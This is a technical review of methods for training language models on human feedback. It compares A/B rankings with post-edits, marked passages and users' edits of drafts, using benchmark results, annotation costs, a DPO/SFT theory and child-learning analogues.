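Nvidia used the data to train two models, starting from Llama 3.3 70B. One writes feedback on an answer, and the other edits the answer to address that feedback. After SFT on the human edits, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems, something the human editors had never done.

Wang and colleagues suspect the token-by-token loss is the cause. Editors keep most of the original text, so a model that copies its input already predicts most of the target correctly.

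The model's greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, may have made this worse. If an answer has twenty places where an editor might make a change, and the model assigns a 5% probability to a change at each, the probability of no change anywhere is only 36%. Greedy decoding still returns the original every time, because copying is more likely than changing at each place.

Only a model that has the original answer in its input can take this shortcut. A chat model trained on corrected answers sees only the user's request, so it has no original answer to copy. It can still learn too little from the few corrected words, as one did when Yakovleva and colleagues applied SFT to full corrected texts.

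To stop the copying, Nvidia trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged originals. A good edit and its unchanged original form an edit pair, so the original text supplied information that SFT on the edit had missed. Reinforcement learning with this reward model eliminated the copying but hardly changed the benchmark scores. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult requests, the score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, within the margin of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, it fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

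### What the feedback and editing models achieved

These scores are for answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, an Nvidia chat model that scored 85.0 on Arena Hard without editing. For a larger gain, the researchers generated eight drafts per request, gave the editing model about sixteen useful comments on each, and had a reward model pick the best result. This raised the score to 92.7, which in March 2025 was slightly above DeepSeek R1 (92.3) and OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4). Newer models have long since surpassed all three.

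In a small test, people compared the full system's answers with the original model's. Of 44 usable comparisons, they judged the edited answer better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21.

The written feedback seems to have helped mainly with difficult requests. An editing model trained without it scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while the equivalent model with feedback scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, the model without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

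Nvidia used both kinds of data to improve Llama 3.3 70B, and the two papers tested it on the same benchmarks:

| Llama 3.3 70B | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.4 | 8.29 |
| With feedback and editing models revising each answer | 74.8 | 9.07 |
| After SFT on revised answers from Nemotron | 88.8 | 8.69 |
| After reinforcement learning from the rankings | 87.0 | 9.24 |

The table shows that rankings alone can produce a large improvement, but it is not a controlled comparison of edits and rankings. Nemotron's answers were much better than Llama's even before editing, so the SFT result is largely due to the stronger model. Revising each answer also takes extra computation every time someone uses the system.

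The rankings were less effective at teaching a reward model what made an answer better. RM-Bench tests this by pairing correct answers with versions that contain a planted error, sometimes in a single word. The reward model trained on the English rankings chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer.

A reward model trained only on the coding rankings scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems, little better than chance. Wang and colleagues think this is because the annotators had also judged comments and coding style, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. Edits might not have solved this problem. The edited coding answers were 782 characters longer on average, probably in part because editors added comments and explanations.

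### How consistent are the rankings?

The HelpSteer3 rankers agreed very closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But the researchers calculated it after keeping the three closest judgements for each pair and discarding pairs where even those were far apart. In the pairs that remained, annotators could prefer different answers only if each preference was slight. The kappa therefore overstates the reliability of a single annotator's judgement.

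People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance, but it fits Meta's decision to discard weak preferences.

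This test may underestimate the consistency of rankings in general. One answer in each pair drew on the person's stored memories and the other didn't, so the choice was often a matter of taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports higher agreement in a different test. When people without AI tools relabelled pairs that others had labelled with such tools, they agreed with the original labels on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones.

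Filtering out unreliable annotators can change the conclusions as well as the agreement figures. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) excluded the most inconsistent annotators from harmfulness ratings, which changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

Neither Meta nor Nvidia reports how often two editors would make the same changes. The bad edits in HelpSteer3 suggest that editors can disagree considerably even when given written feedback to follow.

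### What a ranking costs, and what an edit might

Liu and colleagues put the cost of one ranked pair at $0.10 to $0.70, and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Their annotators worked with existing answers and could use search engines and language models. At these prices, the three to five judgements per pair that HelpSteer3 collected would cost $0.30 to $3.50.

Neither the Llama 3 paper nor the HelpSteer3 paper reports what an edited answer cost or how long it took. A HelpSteer3 edit must have required more than the editor's time, because several people first had to write feedback. Meta made editing optional for Llama 3's answers about images to balance the volume of data against its quality, which also suggests that edits were expensive. The closest published times for chat answers are in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, where marking passages took only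 slightly longer than ranking.

Pay rates also make it hard to estimate the price of an edit from the price of a ranking. Scale AI, which recruited most of the HelpSteer3 annotators, bases pay partly on skill and local cost of living. Annotators in Mexico made up 44% of the editing workforce for general requests, but only 3% of the feedback workforce.

Language models can produce many more rankings than people can for the same money. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs 50 cents and a label from a language model guided by human examples costs 5 cents. The models' labels matched the original human labels on 93% of objective pairs with those examples and 75% without them. People therefore labelled only a small part of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset.

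Even when rankings are inexpensive to collect, they don't record how the two answers differ. Liu and colleagues call this a fundamental flaw of preference data. They considered having language models label the differences, but found it too expensive for millions of pairs.

### Human feedback at the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories still use human contributions but disclose little about what form these take. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* (2026) lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among its training data. That description could cover rankings, edits and answers written from scratch.

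OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions synthetic data and human-generated text, but the human-generated text includes ordinary web pages. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 includes a section on crowd workers. These documents don't give enough information to estimate how much the newest models depend on human rankings or edits.

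## Marking and rewriting disliked passages compared with A/B ranking

In HelpSteer3, reviewers explained what was wrong with an answer and other people fixed it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, from December 2025, annotators marked the passages they disliked, and the model that wrote the answer rewrote them. The researchers compared this with ordinary ranking of two answers, which they call A/B ranking, and timed both tasks.

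### From marked passages to training pairs

GPT-4.1 wrote deliberately hard questions based on restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. One question asked for a staff training programme based on a customer's review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice with the source document in its input.

Four annotators read pairs of answers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked their reasons on a list, and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The marked passages averaged about 80 words.

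Llama then received its answer, the annotator's marks and reasons, and the document. It had to fix one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and could change nearby text to keep the answer coherent. If a step changed too much, the researchers discarded the sequence and had the model try again. This produced 277 rewritten answers with 1,303 steps in all.

Suppose someone asks a model which Nobel Prize Marie Curie won first, and an annotator marks two passages in the answer, one as too wordy and the other ("Chemistry") as wrong.

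| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Marie Curie, a very famous scientist whom many people have heard of, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903. |
| After one step | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903. |
| After two steps | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. |

Each version is treated as better than the one before it, which gives two training pairs. In the pair that removes the wordy description, the preferred text still names the wrong prize. Pairing the original with the last version gives one pair containing both changes, which the researchers call a full rewrite.

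The real rewrites were looser than this. For example, one answer analysed a diner's complaint about sparse toppings at the restaurant Nacho Daddy. Llama turned a short sentence about the diner's expectations into two long ones about well-covered chips and attention to detail.

### Results against ranking and full rewrites

The researchers trained Llama on each kind of pair and compared the models on new questions. People made 263 comparisons on 40 questions, and an automatic judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 on 138 questions. The table gives Elo ratings, under which a model rated $d$ points above another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons. The intervals are for the difference between each model's human rating and the best model's.

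| Training data | Pairs | Rating by people | 95% interval for the difference | Rating by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on the finished rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| A/B ranking | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First step only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Sample of all steps | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
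| All steps | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

In the human ratings, the model trained on all steps led the A/B model by 169 points, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so these ratings are compatible with anything from a negligible advantage to a large one. The automatic judge's interval was narrower, from 77% to 84%.

The researchers credit "minimally contrastive" training signals, but training on full rewrites did about as well as training on single steps. The results are therefore stronger evidence for revising answers than for revising them in small steps. Training only on the first step did worse, at least according to the automatic judge. Those pairs always fix only the leftmost passage and leave all the later faults in the preferred text, as in the Curie sentence that still says "Chemistry".

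The comparison with ranking is weakened because the models differed in more than their data. The models trained on edits first went through SFT on the finished rewrites, while the A/B model started from the original Llama. SFT alone didn't improve the ratings, but it may have prepared the model for preference training, as it did with post-edits. The researchers also tried four losses on each dataset and kept the best, which was DPO for A/B ranking and APO-down for everything else. This is reasonable for comparing complete methods, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pairs themselves. DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the single steps, which fits what other researchers have found with very similar pairs.

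### Seconds per pair and improvement per hour

The full protocol took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone. It yields an average of 10.4 training pairs (the ranked pair and 4.7 edit pairs from each answer), whereas ranking alone yields one. The full protocol therefore takes about 44 seconds per training pair, compared with 419 for ranking alone, so marking looks more than nine times as efficient.

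Pairs from the same answer are not independent. They share a question, a document, an annotator and most of their wording, and the preferred text in one pair is the rejected text in the next. If the annotator misunderstood the question, the mistake may appear in every pair.

A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If $m$ observations all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

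$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With $m = 10.4$ and a correlation of 0.5, the pairs are worth only 1.8 independent ones, at about 250 seconds each. Nobody has measured the correlation for these pairs, and training a model is not the same as taking an average, so this is only an illustration. But the study's own results point the same way. Using all 1,303 steps instead of a sample of 277 raised the human rating by only 14 points, well within the noise.

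OpenAI had the same problem with rankings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked four to nine answers to each request, and nine answers give 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one request in the same update. Lambert explains that averaging over these pairs also stops requests with many answers from dominating the loss.

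A better measure is how much the model improves per hour of annotation. A/B ranking raised Llama's human rating by 82 points and training on all steps raised it by 251, about three times as much. If both datasets needed the same number of annotation sessions, that is 2.8 times as much improvement per hour. The paper doesn't explain how 277 annotated answers gave 277 ranked pairs, though, so the hours behind the two datasets may differ by more than 9%. (A footnote gives the benefit of the extra 9% as a rise from 1612 to 1634. But 1612 is the rating for full rewrites, which need the same marks.)

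A fair test would give each method the same number of annotator hours and repeat the comparison at several different totals, because an advantage at 277 pairs might shrink or grow with more data.

### Why ranking was nearly as slow

To rank two answers, the annotators had to understand a difficult question, skim a document and read two long texts. They had probably noticed most of the faults by the time they had a preference, so marking the faults only meant recording what they had already seen.

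Even so, 36 extra seconds is surprisingly little time for about ten highlights and forty ticked boxes. Marking may have replaced some of the deliberation that goes into ranking without marking. The two times may also not be fully comparable, since the paper doesn't describe who did the ranking-only task or which answers they ranked.

The researchers cite an older study as further evidence that giving reasons takes little extra time, but its figures are less encouraging. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had four people classify film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that supported their verdict. Three took roughly twice as long as when they only classified, and the fourth took more than four times as long. One annotator needed about a minute to classify a review, and marking added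 about 36 seconds, or 58%. The same 36 seconds would add only 9% to a seven-minute task.

Marking should therefore add a lot of time for short answers that people can rank at a glance. It should also take longer if annotators have to look up facts or explain themselves at length. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators compared short chatbot answers in about 57 seconds each. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 275 to 308 seconds.

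An earlier experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), reported in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, came closer to comparing the two methods at equal annotation time. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers to the same question. They used the marks to train separate reward models for irrelevant, false and missing information. Reinforcement learning with these rewards reduced every kind of error more than learning from the comparisons did. However, they used T5-large, which is tiny by current standards, and did not have a model rewrite the marked passages.

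### People diagnose and models rewrite

In the text-span study, the annotators diagnosed the problems and Llama wrote every correction, so their feedback resembled a teacher prompt. This division of work spares annotators from correcting by hand, which took translators about five times as long as marking. The corrections also come from the model being trained, so they should be easier for it to learn.

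The case for this division of labour goes back to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which found that models could often repair their reasoning once someone told them where the mistake was. Models also had difficulty finding faults in prose. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), the best models marked badly written passages with a precision of 0.46 when measured against professional writers' choices, compared with 0.57 between writers.

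Models can now find many problems without help, as GPT-4-turbo's unaided revisions suggested. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured what feedback still adds. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by changing a command to delete every account instead of only inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then revised the answers with or without simulated feedback on the error. The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

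| Model revising the answer | Source of the problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted error | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted error | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaint | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaint | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, but the small one more. The figures for real complaints are less certain, because another model decided whether each problem was fixed and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. Feedback also has to include more than the fact that something is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their previous answer was correct. Their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when they reviewed their answers unaided, and much of that gain came from leaving correct answers unchanged.

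Given these results, some of the "preferred" texts in the text-span study may be no better than the originals. Even with feedback, Qwen3-8B left 22% of planted errors and 47% of real complaints unresolved, and the Llama model that did the study's rewriting is about the same size. The study checked that each step was a single local edit, but not that it fixed the fault. Llama did, however, have the source document to help it.

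Automatic judges can miss real corrections too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when given feedback. A stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected version in 55% of these cases, and in 34% of the equivalent cases with real complaints. This is a reason for some caution about the automatic ratings in the text-span study, though its human judges ranked the models in nearly the same order.

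### Cheaper ways to mark

Nobody seems to have repeated the text-span study's training comparison yet. Its researchers suggest several ways to reduce the annotation work, but they didn't test them. Annotators could read one answer instead of two, mark only the worst one or two passages, or skip the liked passages, which the model doesn't rewrite. They could also leave out the reasons, so the model would have to infer what was wrong. Users could also mark passages in answers to their own questions.

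The researchers think one mark per answer might be enough, because training on a sample of 277 steps worked almost as well as training on all 1,303. But those steps came from answers with all their faults marked, and many started from partly corrected text. Training on only the first step, which is a closer test of a single mark, worked less well.

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese AI company StepFun in which the annotator stops at the first wrong token and replaces it, either by choosing from the model's 20 most probable alternatives or by typing. The model discards the rest of its answer and continues from the correction. The annotator identifies where the answer goes wrong and supplies the start of the right text, but the model still writes almost everything. When StepFun used the tool, annotators typed only 0.9% of the tokens in accepted answers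 and chose another 2.1% from the alternatives.

Three annotators tried this method, ranking and post-editing on 21 image descriptions:

| Method | Median time | Mean time | Training pairs per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a token and continue | 330 s | 516 s | 7.4 |
| Rank four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 6 |
| Post-edit one answer | 681 s | 711 s | 0.95 |

Correcting and continuing was faster than post-editing partly because errors recur. A post-editor has to fix every mention of an object that isn't in the image, while a model that continues from the first correction usually stays consistent with it. Ranking left 10 of the 21 requests without an answer good enough for SFT, whereas the other two methods let annotators keep working until they had one. But the trial was small, each method used different software, and Yang and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the corrections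 to see how much it improves.

They also tested whether models could do the annotator's job. GPT-6 found the exact position of the annotator's first correction in 24% of faulty answers, the highest score among the nine models. That is not far below the agreement between people, since any two of the four people who corrected the same descriptions in a separate sample chose the same position only 31% of the time.

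## Learning from the edits that users make to a model's drafts

People who use a model to write emails, summaries or code often fix its drafts before using them. Unlike Meta's and Nvidia's editors, they aren't paid for this, and the software can keep both versions. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treated the amount of editing as something the model should learn to reduce. They had GPT-4 guess from past edits what the user wanted, such as bullet points, and added the guess to the input for similar documents, without fine-tuning the model. In tests where GPT-4 also played the user, this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

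Misra and colleagues adapted the same two tasks to compare ways of fine-tuning a model on users' edits.

### Three uses of one edit

Suppose a model drafts "Marie Curie, a famous scientist, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903". A user in a hurry changes "Chemistry" to "Physics" but leaves in the needless phrase "a famous scientist". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use the corrected sentence as its target, and direct preference optimization (DPO) can use the two versions as an edit pair.

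The third use turns the edit into a score. Misra and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the user's version, and in their experiments they divide that count by the draft's length. In this example, one change in 13 words gives a score of about 0.08. A second model can learn to predict this score for any draft, and reinforcement learning can then train the first model to write drafts with low predicted scores.

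The cost measures how much the user changed but doesn't account for how much the changes mattered. Deleting "a famous scientist" would count as three changes, so a model trained only to reduce the cost could gain more from dropping the description than from getting the prize right. Misra and colleagues analysed this third method mathematically but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

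### An assumption about how people edit

To prove anything about learning from edits, one needs a model of how people make them. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user who asked for $x$ and received the draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. Let $c(x,y)$ be the average edit cost of that draft. The best model, $\pi^*$, is the one that minimises this cost plus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, which wrote the drafts:

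$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the formula from which DPO starts, with the reward replaced by minus the cost. Misra and colleagues then assume that

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the best model would write the "Physics" sentence nine times as often as the "Chemistry" one, users must be exactly nine times as likely to change "Chemistry" to "Physics" as to change "Physics" to "Chemistry". They may still make some bad edits.

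The assumption makes it legitimate to use DPO. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model of how people compare two answers, but nobody has compared anything here, and one of the two texts doesn't come from the model. A pair of texts can enter the data in two ways: the model writes $y$ and the user turns it into $y'$, or the reverse. The chance that $y'$ is the user's version is therefore

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x,y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid x,y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

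which is the Bradley-Terry formula with costs in place of rewards.

Real users probably violate the assumption. For example, someone who deletes "a famous scientist" from every draft will never add it to a draft that lacks it. The equation then requires the best model to give the longer sentence a probability of exactly 0, but the formula for $\pi^*$ gives a positive probability to any sentence the reference model could have written.

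A second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least probability $\gamma$ of turning it into the best answer in a single edit. $\gamma$ is close to 1 for a thorough user who fixes everything, and small for one who fixes only a single fault.

### What partial edits can teach

With unlimited data, SFT learns to write what users' edited drafts look like. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing brings the distribution of answers closer to the best model's, reducing the distance to at most $1-\gamma$ times what it was. This gives a limit on how much worse than the best model SFT can be:

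$$\text{excess cost} \le \epsilon + K\,(1-\gamma)\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^*)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the original model and the best one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and $K$ is a constant. The term $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data, and halving it takes about four times as many edits. The other term doesn't shrink with more data. If $D$ is 0.6, this second term is $0.06K$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $0.54K$ when $\gamma$ is 0.1.

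This is a worst case. In the paper's own example of users who satisfy the assumptions, people choose their final text regardless of the draft, so SFT would reach the best model no matter how small $\gamma$ was. But the Curie sentence illustrates the general worry. The hurried user's version still contains "a famous scientist", so SFT trains the model to write that phrase.

DPO can do better because it learns only that the user's version improves on the draft. Suppose one user changes "Chemistry" to "Physics" but keeps the description, while another deletes the description but keeps "Chemistry". DPO can learn from the two pairs to prefer both "Physics" and the shorter sentence, and so favour a sentence with both improvements, which neither user wrote.

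The bound for DPO accordingly has no leftover term. The excess cost can be as small as one likes, provided that the number of edits $n$ is at least of the order of

$$\frac{C^2}{s^2\,\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure. (The main text of the paper has $C$ here, but the full proof gives $C^2$.) The coverage factor $C$ compares a trained model's errors in ranking its own answers with its errors on the answers in the data. If the model starts to write kinds of answer that never appeared in the data, $C$ can be enormous.

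The number $s$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the models can reach. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so allowing margins of 5 multiplies the required number of edits by about 1,400. More edits are needed because a text's win reveals little about the size of its margin when the win was almost certain.

DPO's advantage over SFT also depends on a doubtful assumption in the proof, that each user's version comes from the best model regardless of the draft. If people edited like that, SFT would reach the best model too. For partial edits, one would have to define $C$ by the pairs that users produce. Those pairs differ in only one or two respects, which could make $C$ large, and the amount of data DPO needs would then depend after all on how thoroughly users edit.

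For the method that learns to predict the cost, the bound requires the original drafts to cover the best model's answers, and it is better when the cost function is simple. None of the three methods is best in every case, so choosing between them requires experiments.

### Thorough and partial users in simulation

Misra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to write the drafts and Qwen3-32B to simulate the users. The users had preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", for each of four kinds of document. Llama was not given these preferences or the kind of document, so it had to infer both from the text and the edits.

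Thorough users, which the paper calls strong, edited each draft to satisfy the whole list. Partial (weak) users picked some of the preferences at random and ignored the rest. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user and trained separate models on them. They then measured how much thorough users changed in 200 new drafts, and averaged over three runs. In this table of mean edit distance, a lower score is better:

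| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, SFT learned much more from thorough edits than from partial ones, as the theory predicts. For emails, the difference was small. DPO learned equally well from both kinds of edits for emails, which also fits the theory. But for summaries, DPO on thorough edits did worse than both DPO on partial edits and no training, and a thorough user's greater $\gamma$ gives no reason to expect this.

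DPO's lead over SFT on partially edited summaries may be due to chance, because SFT's score there varied by about 0.19 between runs. When Llama 3.3 70B simulated the test users instead, SFT scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78. DPO still led on emails after that change, scoring 0.34 to SFT's 0.30 with thorough edits and 0.39 to 0.30 with partial ones.

Adding the two losses worked far better for summaries than either loss alone. The same combination had made preference training work on Russian post-edits. For partially edited emails, however, it was no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect that they gave the SFT loss the wrong weight, because they chose it by the probability the model assigned to held-out edits rather than by how much editing the model's own drafts needed.

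The last method keeps the SFT, DPO and combined models and picks one for each new request. It favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, with an allowance for models it has tried less often. It was not the best method in any column, but its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, practically the same as the combined loss's (0.161) and much smaller than SFT's (0.58) or DPO's (0.87). It also had an advantage, since it could learn from the test users' edits while the other methods stayed fixed.

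The models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off drafts from every method after 200 characters of repetition, so the scores are for drafts with this cutoff applied. Likelihood displacement could cause this repetition, but the paper doesn't report the probabilities that would confirm it. The proof for DPO assumes that no answer's probability moves more than a fixed factor from its starting point.

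These simulated edits were also far from minimal. Users made about 0.95 changes per word to the untrained model's summaries. The listed preferences concerned style and format, so the scores can't be used to tell which method best corrects a false statement. The researchers also didn't train a model on ranked pairs of independent drafts, so it is unknown whether the edits were more useful for training than rankings would have been.

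A model playing a user may edit more readily than a person. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the preferences, so they had to ask it first whether the draft needed any changes. They also had three people edit 20 summaries to fit given preferences, and these people left 60% of the summaries from Gao's method unchanged. But the three editors had received the preferences as instructions and didn't need the summaries for anything.

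### What people change in their own work

For training, Yao and colleagues used medical notes that doctors and scribes had corrected without instructions from the researchers. These edits changed about 6% of the tokens, whereas summaries that people had written independently differed from the AI's in 46% of tokens. Real edits can thus be much closer to minimal corrections than the simulated ones were. But the researchers couldn't tell which changes fixed errors and which reflected a doctor's taste.

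The notes came from only ten physicians, and their conversations were longer than those in the original training data. SFT on the edits lowered the model's ROUGE-1 score on the original kind of conversation from 36.1 to 34.3. The researchers raised it to 36.3 by mixing in examples from the original data and penalising the words that edits had removed. To apply the penalty to the original examples, they treated the human summaries as edits of the model's own summaries.

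*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they sent. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

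Programmers edit much less. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 code completions that 1,141 developers had accepted from 20 models, the newest from early 2025. Developers either left most completions whole or deleted them entirely. They abandoned 31% within 15 minutes, and in 36% of cases they added less than 5% of the final code.

A deletion is good evidence that something was wrong with the model's code, but it doesn't show what the right code is. Treating the deletion as an edit pair would make empty text the preferred answer, which could teach a model to write nothing.

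Developers often did more than correct the completions. Over half of the recorded versions changed what the code did, while 14% improved its quality and 10% adapted details such as names and values. Half of the edit histories lasted longer than 50 minutes, and one lasted 283 days. A change made after months may reflect a new plan for the program rather than a fault in the completion.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models can infer the finished code from a developer's first edit. On 15 problems they wrote for the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.71 out of 1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.69. The frontier models made 71% of their errors by reverting the developer's edit to the original completion. They also over-edited, as translators did, changing an average of 3.5 lines unnecessarily.

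Fine-tuning smaller models on the real edits reduced the unnecessary changes to 1.5 lines. The best of these models, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.53, still well below the two leaders. *NES* (2025) describes a product built with such training at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The system learns from developers' editing histories to suggest their next edit. More than 20,000 developers at the company use it, and they accept 43% or 52% of its suggestions, depending on the measure.

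### Drafts that nobody edits

Users may leave a draft untouched because it is good, or because they didn't notice an error or didn't think it worth fixing. Liang and colleagues had no tests to run on the code in their data, so they couldn't say how much of the untouched code was correct. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that about 60% of the code the agents wrote survived into the versions that users saved to their projects. Survival is somewhat stronger evidence of quality than the lack of an immediate edit, but code with an undiscovered bug can survive too.

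When a user leaves a draft unchanged, its effect on training depends on which of the three methods is used. SFT makes the draft more probable, including any errors. The draft has no effect in DPO, because the two texts in the pair are identical and every term cancels. The cost method gives it a score of 0, the best possible.

Users may discard the worst drafts instead of editing them. Liang and colleagues' data contain only completions that developers accepted, and clinicians who ignore an AI's reply and write their own produce no edits to it. A record of edits therefore overrepresents drafts that were nearly good enough, and a model trained on it gets little information about its most serious failures.

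Unnoticed errors also affect which answer counts as best. Suppose a smoothly written draft contains one false word that only one reader in ten notices and corrects, while a true draft contains a clumsy word that half of its readers replace. The false draft receives 0.1 changes on average and the true draft 0.5, so the false draft is better by this measure. The theorems define the best model by the same measure, so a method that came close to that model would still favour the false draft.

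## Language models taught with the feedback that children and students receive

A model already writes fluently when it is trained on users' edits, whereas children receive feedback while they are still learning to talk. Several research groups have tried to reproduce the child's situation with small models trained from scratch.

### Attempts and demonstrations

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, paired an untrained GPT-2 with a teacher, a model of the same design that had already trained for 100,000 steps. Both received the first five tokens of a sentence and continued it. The student's continuation was the trial and the teacher's was the demonstration. Each then earned a reward of

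$$r = \log(\hat{n}/n)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the student had trained so far and $\hat{n}$ is an estimate of the step at which such text normally appears. The estimate came from another model, fine-tuned on 2.5 million samples from the teacher's own training history. A student that wrote at step 500 what a model usually writes at step 5,000 earned a positive reward, but the same text at step 50,000 earned a negative one. One step of reinforcement learning on both continuations followed every three steps of ordinary next-word training.

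The researchers compared four kinds of training, with five runs of each. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it) had fallen a set part of the way from its highest level to its lowest. These are the training steps needed for common words, converted from the logarithms in the paper:

| Training | Halfway | Average of thresholds from 50% to 95% |
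|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 870 | 1,510 |
| With trials | 790 | 1,580 |
| With demonstrations | 400 | 1,410 |
| With trials and demonstrations | 130 | 890 |

Trials had little effect unless the student model also received demonstrations, and the combination worked best in all but one of the comparisons. The advantage appeared early in training and faded. By the end, models given both had learned about as many words as models given neither, and did equally well on tests of language understanding.

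Ma and colleagues call this corrective feedback, but the teacher wrote its demonstration by continuing the same five tokens, without using the student's attempt. A trial and its demonstration are therefore more like a ranked pair, with a score for each text, than an error and its correction. The teacher had also trained ten times as long as the students ever did, so its demonstrations could pass on what it had learned. When the researchers kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, students learned those words more slowly.

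### Corrections in the BabyLM Challenge

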